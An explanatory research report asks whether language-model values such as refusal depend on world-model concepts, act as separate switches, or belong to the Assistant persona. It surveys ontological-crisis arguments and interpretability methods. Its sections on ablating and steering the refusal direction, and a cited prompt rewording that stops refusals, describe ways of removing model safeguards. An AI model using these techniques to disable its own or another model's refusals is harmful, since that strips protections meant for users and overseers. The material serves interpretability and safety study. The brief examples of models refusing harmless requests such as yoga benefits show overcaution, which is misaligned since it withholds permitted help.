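# Whether language model values are encoded through world-model concepts or stored separately

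## What is being asked, and what must a reader know first?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and most people use one through a chat assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. These assistants behave as if they had values, declining some requests and readily helping with others with some consistency. It is much less clear how the network encodes these dispositions. They might depend on the model's general representation of the world, or they might be stored separately from it.

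A user writes that he wants to make his business partner ill and asks what he could put in the man's coffee. The assistant declines. At least three different arrangements inside the network would produce this refusal.

The refusal may depend on the model's concept of harm. In learning to predict text about people, the network has learned what poison does to them, and it may refuse because it represents the request as one that would hurt somebody. The value behind the refusal would then be a *concept-read value*, meaning that its mechanism takes the model's current concept as input, so changing the concept changes what the model values. For example, if the model came to represent the act as harmless, it would stop refusing.

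The refusal may instead be a *free-standing switch*, a behaviour with its own trigger that does not depend on the concept it seems to be about. If training paired many requests like this one with refusals, the model could have learned to react to features that those requests happen to share, such as the word "poison". Such a switch can cause a refusal even when the concept would not. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How to kill the lights in my room?", which contains a violent verb. A model could refuse this request while correctly representing it as harmless.

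The refusal may instead come from the character that the model is portraying. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, including the Assistant that users talk to. On that account, the model refuses because it represents the Assistant as someone who would not help a poisoner. This is a *character-held value*, one the model acts on because it represents the Assistant as having it. When the model continues a crime novel in the poisoner's voice, that particular reason for refusing no longer applies.

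A real model may well mix these. The Assistant's aversion to harm depends on some concept of harm, so a character-held value can also be concept-read indirectly. Switches can also be combined with characters. Marks and colleagues consider a model that simulates its characters faithfully but whose output then passes through a learned content filter, such as one against sexual material. They also consider a "router", a simple learned mechanism that selects which character speaks in a way that serves an aim none of the characters has. Different values in the same model can also take different forms. For example, its refusal of poisoning requests could be a switch, while its dislike of flattery could belong to the Assistant.

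The answer matters because a model's concepts may later change. A value read from a concept would shift with that concept. A separately stored switch would keep firing at its old triggers, whether or not they still marked anything harmful. A value held through the Assistant character would depend on what happened to the model's picture of the Assistant. In the extreme case, which writers on AI safety call an ontological crisis, an agent's concepts for describing the world change so much that its goal is no longer well defined.

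All of the arrangements produce the same polite refusal to the would-be poisoner, so researchers can't tell them apart from the reply alone. They look instead at how a model learned to refuse during training and at what it computes while refusing.

### How developers train an assistant

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The result is a *base model*. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some method of multiplication. They also describe a story in which a former colleague asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Continuing that story requires some model of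 what David believes and intends. A language model's *world model* is the set of representations it has learned in order to predict text about the world, including people and itself. A *persona* is a character, real or fictional, that the model can simulate.

A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an Assistant, then adjust the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely in the Assistant's turns and harmful ones less likely. The Assistant is therefore also a persona, the one whose replies a chat model learns to produce.

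The two phases differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The reasoning version then went through three stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, all the base stages together took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, although the team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days.

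The phases of training can overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in a late stage of base training to prepare the model for the training that followed, so even a base model may have been trained on text that looks like an assistant's.

With that caveat, the division helps show when a mechanism arose. A representation of harm that already exists in the base model is unlikely to be a by-product of refusal training, whereas a mechanism that appears only afterwards probably came from post-training. Olmo 3 suits this comparison because its developers published the intermediate versions as well as the final ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), for example, follows a representation of moral content through 25 stages of the model's training.

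### Activations, layers and directions

The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and the result of a further calculation on the vector alone. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given token and layer is called an *activation*. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, while the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. Because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the activation at the end of a request can carry information about the whole request.

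In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) start from the widespread hypothesis that models represent concepts as *directions*, lines in activation space along which some property varies. Earlier researchers had reported directions for truth, sentiment and humour, among other things. The usual way to find a direction, such as one for harm in a list of 4,096 numbers, is the *difference of means*, which needs only basic arithmetic.

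Suppose that an activation had three numbers, and that four requests produced these activations at the same layer and the same token position:

| Request | Activation | Reading along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Poison a business partner | (7, 1, 3) | 5.0 |
| Forge a signature | (3, 3, 3) | 4.2 |
| Bake a lemon cake | (1, −1, 4) | −0.2 |
| Mend a bicycle tyre | (3, −3, 2) | −0.6 |

The two harmful requests average (5, 2, 3) and the two harmless ones (2, −2, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction:

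r = (5, 2, 3) − (2, −2, 3) = (3, 4, 0)

The length of r is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing r by it gives a vector of length 1, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying an activation by r̂ number by number and adding the products gives how far the activation lies along the direction. For the poisoning request, this is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 5. The last column of the table lists these readings, which separate the two groups widely. The first number of the activation alone would not separate them, since the forged signature and the bicycle tyre both have a 3 there. The third number does not affect the reading, because its average is the same in both groups.

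Actual studies do the same with more numbers and more prompts. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used 32 of each in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A difference of means picks up whatever distinguishes the two groups on average, intended or not. If all the harmful requests were long and all the harmless ones short, r would partly measure length. The problem is worse for refusal because harmful requests are mostly also the ones the model refuses, so a direction that separates them from ordinary requests could track the harm, the coming refusal, or a blend of the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute two directions. Their *harmfulness direction* is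 the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the last token of the user's instruction. Their *refusal direction* is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, taken a few tokens later, after the formatting markers between the user's words and the reply.

### Steering and ablation

A direction that separates two groups may have no effect on what the model writes, because the network might compute it and not use it further. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model is running and observe what it writes.

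*Steering* adds the direction to the activations, with a factor α that sets the strength:

x′ = x + αr

With α = 1, the vector for the lemon cake request changes from (1, −1, 4) to (4, 3, 4). Its reading rises from −0.2 to 4.8, slightly above the harmful requests' average of 4.6. The later layers then continue from the altered vector. If the model now refuses to give a cake recipe, the direction has some causal effect on refusal.

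*Ablation* removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x · r̂ is the reading from the table. For the poisoning request it is 5, so subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) from (7, 1, 3) gives (4, −3, 3), whose reading is zero. Ablation would also set the cake request's reading to zero, so position along the line would no longer distinguish the two requests, while everything at right angles to it would remain. A behaviour that disappears under ablation depended on something along that line. Ablation therefore tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, whereas steering tests whether it is enough to produce one.

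Arditi and colleagues applied both to refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In one steering example, they asked Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, for three physical health benefits of yoga and added the refusal direction as it answered. The model refused on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Perhaps the intervention changed how the model represented yoga and this led to the refusal, which would fit a concept-read value. Or perhaps it triggered the refusal directly, which would fit a switch, and the model mentioned danger because such text often follows "I am unable to". Telling these explanations apart takes further tools, which have their own pitfalls, such as *interchange patching*, which copies part of the activations from one prompt into the run of another.

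### What counts as a value

In this report, a *value* is a model's stable disposition to favour, avoid or refuse certain things, as measured by its behaviour. The definition applies whether or not the model has experiences. A model's statements about its own principles have no special authority under this definition, because they may not match its behaviour.

A model can reveal a value in this sense without refusing anything. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. On heads, it would work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and on tails, it would write a program to calculate how toxic chemicals in a city's water supply could do the most harm. In earlier tests, the dice problem was among the tasks this model most preferred and the poisoning program among those it least preferred. The message broke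 off just before the result of the toss, and the model had to predict the next word, still in the user's turn. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over fifty variants, with the preferred task sometimes on heads and sometimes on tails, the model systematically gave more probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. The base model that Anthropic had trained it from typically stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations, including preferences that belong to the network as a whole and traits of the Assistant that carry over into other text, so the test measures a value but doesn't show where in the model it is located.

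Most of the evidence concerns refusal, largely because refusal is easy to study. Refusals tend to contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", which makes them easy to count. Arditi and colleagues score a reply as a refusal if it includes any phrase from a fixed list. They recognize that this is crude, and have a second model check separately whether the reply contains harmful content. Collections of harmful requests already exist, and the decision whether to refuse usually shows in the first few words of the reply, so experimenters know roughly where to look for it.

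The same convenience makes refusal a narrow example of a value, because a decision that is close to yes-or-no reveals little about what a model would favour if it had a choice. Some refusals have no moral content. Joad and colleagues include refusals of requests that lack necessary information, requests the model has no means of carrying out, questions that treat it as if it had a body, and harmless requests that models turn down by mistake. Refusal is also only one of the decisions a model makes about harm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) treats it as separate from judging an act and from acting under an incentive. A model might say that poisoning is wrong when asked and refuse to explain how to do it, but still take the harmful step when a task rewards it.

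## What do ontological crisis arguments assume about values?

Defining a value by behaviour leaves open whether it depends on any concept. Most writers on ontological crises start with an agent whose goal someone has already stated in the terms of its world model, then consider what happens when those terms change. These agents are mostly idealised, with either a goal that a programmer wrote by hand or unlimited computing power.

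### De Blanc's corridor

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) states the problem mathematically. His agent uses a model of its environment to predict the results of its actions, and rates those results with a utility function that assigns a number to each state in the model. If the agent later adopts a better model with different states, the old function doesn't assign numbers to them. The agent can't evaluate its plans until it translates the function to the new model.

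De Blanc describes an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

A programmer could avoid the difficulty by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate its inputs, which are only a proxy for those changes.

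His formal setup has an old ontology, O₀, and a new one, O₁, each with a finite number of hidden states. The possible actions and observations are the same in both. At each time step, the agent takes an action x, and the model moves from its current state to a new one with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

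To carry the utility across, de Blanc looks for a map φ from the *new* states to the *old* ones. For each new state s, φ gives a probability distribution over old states t, and the utility of s is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

A good map should depend only on the structure of the two models and ignore how anyone has labelled the states. If the models have nearly the same structure, the map should be nearly one-to-one. De Blanc therefore adds a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and measures how well each model can simulate the other. To simulate an action in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, takes the action there, and translates the result back. The two maps are good to the extent that these approximations hold for every action x:

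φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The top line concerns what happens next, and the bottom line concerns what the agent observes. De Blanc scores each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and uses a program to adjust both maps to minimize the total.

He tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, stays where it is if it walks into an end, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has utility 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran his program ten times from random starting points. The runs settled on several different solutions, and the best of them gave this φ:

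| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Utility carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new middle square counts as roughly half of each old middle square, and the right end maps to the right end. The agent should still go to the right end and stand there, as most people would expect.

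De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it, but this holds much less for the middle of the corridor than for the ends. By his figures, the new middle square comes back as itself with probability 0.276 and as each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36. The goal survives because it lies at an end, where the agent can tell exactly where it is from its observations. In this example, a goal defined over inputs would have survived just as well. If the goal had been the old third square, the same map would have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new third square 0.496, and it is hard to say whether the second value is right.

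De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it applies to only one class of ontologies and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when time steps differ in length, or when the model is continuous. He also suggests that one might drop the distinction between old and new models, give the agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and have it generalise to the rest, but he doesn't say how it would generalise.

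### Diamonds, spare change and ghosts

Goals about the physical world show the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer larger than physics allows. He chose diamond because its definition looks precise. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to exactly four others. If this goal proves hard to specify, the complexity of human values is not the reason.

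Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why this is hard. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment, and it also carried Yudkowsky's problem. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and its utility function counts type-6 objects that bond to exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent considers only hypotheses in which the universe consists of such atoms. When it meets evidence for quantum physics, the simplest hypothesis available to it is that an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation, so its goal would still be well defined but would no longer concern the material people call diamond.

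The programmers wanted the agent to conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons and to carry on. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and reports no candidate formula for it. The article adds that the problem can arise without new physics, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds out what underlies quarks. This version of the problem is the closest to a neural network's situation, since a network's representations can change in further training while the world it describes stays the same.

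*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a world model of everyday objects such as coins and pets. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the program crashes when the new model doesn't provide one.

People supposedly go through something similar. The wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that have become obsolete or even nonsensical. Dai doubts that this is much of a crisis, because a world of gods, people and inert matter differs little from the same world without the gods, at least compared with a world of particles. Dai thinks people mostly avoid the real crisis by keeping their everyday ontology and using physics only when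 they need a better prediction.

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, recasts the problem as one between a human and an AI trying to help. He models the human as an agent with a causal model of the world in which most variables are *latent*, meaning that the human infers them and never observes them directly. Trees and other people's happiness are both latent in this sense. He argues that human values are functions of these latent variables, and that they concern the variables' actual values. For example, someone who cares about a friend wants the friend to be happy, not just to look convincingly happy.

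If the AI adopts the human's world model, it takes on the human's mistakes. If it uses a better model, the variables that the human cares about may not exist in that model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. He thinks "ghost" probably corresponds to nothing in the world, whereas "tree" picks out a pattern that even an alien could find useful, since examining one tree provides information about others. The *pointers problem* is to determine which things in the world, if any, the variables a human cares about correspond to, and what it means for them to correspond.

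Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, agrees that the simple case is harmless: if there are no ghosts, there is nothing to do for them. A harder case is someone whose reasons for honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives all rest on keeping ancestral ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop every value the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which values are worth keeping. The discovery doesn't settle which of these to do, and Demski's point is that the person may not trust their own first reaction.

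### The premise, and two conclusions from it

De Blanc's states, Arbital's type-6 objects and Wentworth's latent variables are all elements of a world model that serve as inputs to values. The shared premise is that values "point into" the world model, or in this report's terms, that they are concept-read.

People draw two different conclusions from the premise that values are encoded through world-model concepts. Some conclude that when a concept is revised, the value carries over to the revised concept, and others that the value no longer refers to anything. Both can't be true of the same value under the same revision, and the premise alone implies neither, because the outcome also depends on what happens to the link between the value and the concept during the revision.

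The value moves with the concept if its mechanism can still access the concept after the revision. Suppose the spare-change robot learns that some metal discs it used to ignore are foreign coins. Its category of coins now includes the discs, and the utility function still reads that category, so the robot starts collecting them. Its goal was never undefined, even though its behavior changed. A revision can also change only the description of a concept. If the robot learns that coins are made of atoms but keeps its category of coins, it will go on collecting the same objects.

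The value points at nothing if its mechanism needs an input that the new world model doesn't supply in a usable form. The prankster caused this failure in the robot. The coins were still on the floor, and the positions of the particles implied where they were, but the robot couldn't calculate coins from particles. With a suitable φ, it could have carried on. If Dai is right about the believer, by contrast, her concept of a god survives with nothing falling under it, so the goal of pleasing God remains meaningful but gives her nothing to do. The change could still upset much of her behaviour, depending on how much of it she had justified by that goal.

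Whether a suitable translation exists is partly a mathematical question. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two models that make the same predictions about some observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They assume *mediation* in both models, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known. They find that a latent variable Λ in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the latent variable in the other exactly when Λ also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ alone determines Λ and so does X₂ alone.

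The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other. The proof works because any information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through whatever mediates between them. Each of them determines Λ, so they share information about Λ, and the other model's latent variable must contain it. Without redundancy the guarantee fails, because the other model could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, and X₁ might not determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

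If Λ belongs to the old ontology and the other variable to the new one, this is the direction de Blanc's φ needs, with the old concept calculated from the new ones. His temperature-keeping agent would be in a fairly good position, provided that the new physics agreed with the old about the relevant observations. But some sets of observables have no natural latent, and the theorem establishes only that a translation exists, not that an agent's values will use it.

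Even an agent that has the translation might not use it. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is disordered kinetic energy. The article recommends that they keep valuing heat under its new description, and explicitly presents this as a norm for how to respond. An agent would be consistent whether it valued kinetic energy as it once valued warmth or stopped caring about warmth altogether. Whether the value survives therefore depends on something else about how the agent works.

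The problem is harder when a concept splits. If the species had counted both chilli peppers and fireplaces as warm, learning that they are physically different would not settle which of them it should still value. Arbital's diamond maximiser would face a similar choice over carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The article compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental capacities that matter in a person but lack others. Redefining the category in terms of parts settles such cases, so it is itself a decision about values.

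### Values without a utility function

A natural objection is that trained networks aren't built like any of these agents. De Blanc's agent has a utility function that assigns a number to every state, and nobody writes such a function into a language model.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, makes a related argument about rational agents in general. He rejects the view that preferences must be a function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. He favours an alternative, drawing on work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values directly to events it can think about. The agent can then value tables and chairs as directly as quarks, without ever having to evaluate a whole universe. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe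 that they have expectations about propositions.

This removes one source of crisis, since an agent that values human welfare directly doesn't need to restate it in terms of particles whenever physics advances. But the premise remains, because an agent that assigns a value to the event "my neighbour is in pain" still relies on concepts of neighbours and pain. A review published with Demski's essay accepts that the ontology problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution in the essay, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent frames its propositions or how their desirability changes with new observations.

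A commenter on Arbital's article raises an objection that applies more directly to learned systems. An agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same ability to work out what a programmer is under a new physics. Its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its other beliefs. The commenter suspects that the crisis is an artefact of the toy problem, in which people are tempted to specify a world by hand and then define diamond within it.

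That is a good reason to doubt that learned values will often end up referring to nothing. But it shows only that the *concept* would update with the agent's beliefs. The value would also update only if its mechanism kept reading the concept as it changed. If the value were a free-standing switch, a network could understand the new situation and still behave as before.

So a network without a utility function can still satisfy the premise, which requires only that a change in the concept would change the behaviour. The premise is false of a switch, so neither conclusion about revision follows in that case. One model may hold values of several kinds, and whether the premise is true of each is an empirical question.

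Competent behaviour alone isn't enough to answer that question. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, describes a theorem showing that an agent's competent responses to changes in its environment imply a causal model of that environment. An observer who knows the agent's utility function can extract this model from the agent's choices. But the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

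## How could one tell where a value is stored?

The three arrangements predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes only one thing about the network. Suppose an assistant refuses to help one user poison his business partner but helps another bake a lemon cake. An experimenter could steer the model's concept of harm, steer refusal itself, change how the model represents the Assistant, or train the model into a different belief. The table gives the predictions for a model whose refusals all come from one arrangement, assuming the interventions have no side effects.

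| Change | Concept-read value | Free-standing switch | Character-held value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the harm concept so that the cake request registers as harmful | Refuses the cake | Still helps with the cake | Refuses the cake, as long as the Assistant is the one speaking |
| Add the refusal direction to the cake request | Refuses the cake | Refuses the cake | Refuses the cake |
| Alter the representation of the Assistant, so that it no longer minds harm | Still refuses the poisoner | Still refuses the poisoner | Helps the poisoner |
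| Train the model to believe that the poison is harmless | Helps with the request | Still refuses, because the trigger is still there | Helps, because the Assistant no longer has a reason to refuse |
| Train the model to believe that the Assistant helps with anything | Still refuses the poisoner | Still refuses the poisoner | Helps the poisoner |

Steering the refusal direction, as in the yoga example, gives the same result in every column because steering at the last step works regardless of what would normally lead to a refusal.

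Steering the concept distinguishes a switch from the other two arrangements, and altering the Assistant distinguishes a value held by the character from one that depends directly on the concept. Training a new belief about poison tests much the same thing as steering the concept, but it is closer to what ontological crisis arguments are about because the model's own learning changes the concept.

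Even when steering the concept of harmfulness makes a model refuse, the experimenter may have accidentally steered refusal directly. Counting refusals would not distinguish these explanations, so Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which they predict opposite answers. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering that makes the instruction seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal should favour "No", the refusing word.

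### Interchange patching

If a model mixes the arrangements, most of these tests will give partial effects. Interchange patching can then measure how much of a decision depends on a given piece of information.

The method needs a pair of requests that match in wording but differ in the respect under study. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives the example of one user who wants help embezzling from an employer and another who wants help handling the employer's funds honestly. The experimenter runs the model on both requests and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, then runs the embezzlement request again with its activation at that point replaced by the one from the honest request. The later layers compute from the replacement. If the model becomes less likely to refuse, the decision depends on something that differs between the two activations.

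Copying whole activations from one prompt to another doesn't reveal what in them causes a behavior. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) describes 13 cases in which a model refused a prompt but stopped refusing when the prompt was changed to question its own central claim and then reaffirm it. Replacing the changed prompt's layer 52 activations over its last 21 tokens with those from the original prompt restored the refusal in 12 cases. The cause therefore lies somewhere in those activations, but it could be any difference between the two prompts' activations.

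To narrow it down, the experimenter copies only part of the difference. Suppose that the embezzlement request has the activation a = (6, 3, 3) and the honest one b = (−1, 2, 5), and take the direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) that separated harmful from harmless requests in the earlier example. The patch along that direction alone is:

a′ = a + ((b − a) · r̂) r̂

The difference b − a is (−7, −1, 2), and its reading along r̂ is −4.2 − 0.8 = −5. The patch therefore adds −5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−3, −4, 0), which gives a′ = (3, −1, 3). The reading along r̂ falls from 6 to 1, its value for the honest request, while the part of the activation at right angles to r̂ remains that of the embezzlement request. If copying the whole activation lowered the chance of refusal by 40 percentage points and this partial patch lowered it by 30, the harm direction would account for three quarters of the effect. The experimenter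 then repeats the partial patch with randomly chosen directions, which should have almost no effect.

Steering can't provide this fraction. The experimenter chooses both the vector and its strength, so steering shows how the later layers respond to a signal that the model may never produce when it reads ordinary requests. A patch uses the difference that the network computed between two actual requests, at its original size. Ablation is closer to patching, but it removes the information altogether, and the result may be unlike the activation for any request.

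Partial patches have a related weakness, since they combine pieces of two activations that may never occur together. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) cites earlier findings that such a patch can affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The note collects measurement errors from one researcher's programme on refusal. Nobody outside the programme has confirmed them yet, but several are easy to check.

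Patching can mislead when the behaviour being tested has little room to change. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, already refused the harmful requests 83% to 100% of the time, so patches between matched requests raised refusal in some pairs and lowered it in others. The same patches moved the model's moral judgements consistently, which suggests that the method itself worked.

Patching too late can also give misleading results. When Reblitz-Richardson patched harmful content out of Llama's activations at layers 8, 12 and 14, the refusal signal weakened, but at layer 16 it hardly changed, apparently because earlier layers had already determined the refusal. In a comparison at layer 16, Llama's refusals had seemed much harder to undo than Olmo 3's, but about three quarters of that gap disappeared at layer 12.

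### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Researchers often show that a model represents something by decoding it, which means predicting a property of the request from the model's activations. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares requests in ordinary conversation with requests that pass through a software tool. A harm direction from the conversations also scored harmful tool requests above harmless ones in 76% to 91% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

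Information about harm is therefore still in the activations. As the paper points out, the model could still fail to turn this information into a decision to refuse, or it could decide to refuse but run the tool before expressing that decision. Even perfect decoding of harm is compatible with a free-standing switch, because the network might compute harm for some other purpose, such as predicting how a story continues.

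*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses 16 directions to describe how moral and neutral texts differ in Olmo 3. Patching one of them between matched requests reproduced only 3% of the full patch's effect on refusal and 5% of its effect on moral judgement, even though it would be the natural candidate for what refusal depends on. Of the 16, it accounts for the most variation and lies closest to the harm direction.

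### What a cosine can show

A cosine similarity near zero between two directions doesn't by itself show that a model stores the two things separately, because a layer can compute the component along one direction from the component along the other. Many claims of separateness rest on this measure. Suppose that the harm direction is (1, 0, 0) and the refusal direction is (0, 0, 1), so that their cosine is exactly 0, and that the next layer adds the harm component along the refusal direction. An activation of (5, 2, 0) then becomes (5, 2, 5), and the model refuses. If an experimenter first removes the harm component, the activation stays at (0, 2, 0) and the model doesn't refuse. The value in this example would be concept-read even though the two directions are perpendicular.

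Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues looked for this effect in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They started with the usual difference-of-means refusal direction and trained a second direction that also controls refusal, constrained to be exactly perpendicular to the first. Removing either direction at a given layer can't change the other's strength at that layer. But when they removed one throughout the network, on 128 harmful instructions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*, under which removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They found a pair in Gemma 2 2B that nearly meets this standard.

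Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, report a similar case for personas. Their direction for a compliant character has a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. If the character direction simply cancelled the refusal direction, the cosine would be near −1. Steering towards the character still lowers refusal, so the effect must occur through later computation. The cosine can also depend on the layer at which it is measured. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

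A high cosine can also mislead, because directions computed from overlapping sets of prompts are similar by construction. If a model refuses every harmful request in a test set and answers every harmless one, then "harmful minus harmless" and "refused minus answered" are the same subtraction, and their cosine, measured at the same token, would be 1 whatever the model represents. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.977 between the two directions at the end of the instruction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and calls this "close to tautological" because the prompt sets overlap. The cosine is 0.49 inside the model's written reasoning, where the overlap is smaller.

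Joad and colleagues show how much a measured "refusal direction" depends on the choice of prompts. They repeatedly drew small samples of harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full set. When they replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones that the model also refused, the average fell to about 0.10. Both procedures compare refused requests with answered ones, so either result could be called a "refusal direction". The 0.96 shows that the first procedure is repeatable, but not that it isolates refusal. To separate harm from refusal, researchers need cases where only one is present, such as harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers.

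It is also hard to say what counts as a small cosine. Between two random directions in a space of n equally important dimensions, the typical size is about 1/√n. For activations of 4,096 numbers, that is 1/64, or 0.016. But activations vary much more along some directions than others. The *participation ratio* estimates how many dimensions are effectively in use:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th of a set of perpendicular axes, chosen so that variation along each axis is uncorrelated with variation along the others. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. Reblitz-Richardson found ratios between about 9 and 15 in four models at the last token before the reply, where researchers usually measure refusal. With 15 effective dimensions, the typical cosine between unrelated directions is about 0.26.

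Interpreting a cosine therefore requires a *matched null*, a comparison with random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, the directions for refusing and for moral judgement have a cosine of 0.32 at this token. That would be enormous if activations varied equally across 4,096 dimensions, but 5% of matched random directions exceed 0.42. In Olmo 3, the cosine is 0.10 and the null's 95th percentile is 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson takes the low cosine in Olmo 3 as a sign that the model actively separates the two directions. That seems too strong, since roughly a third of matched random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular.

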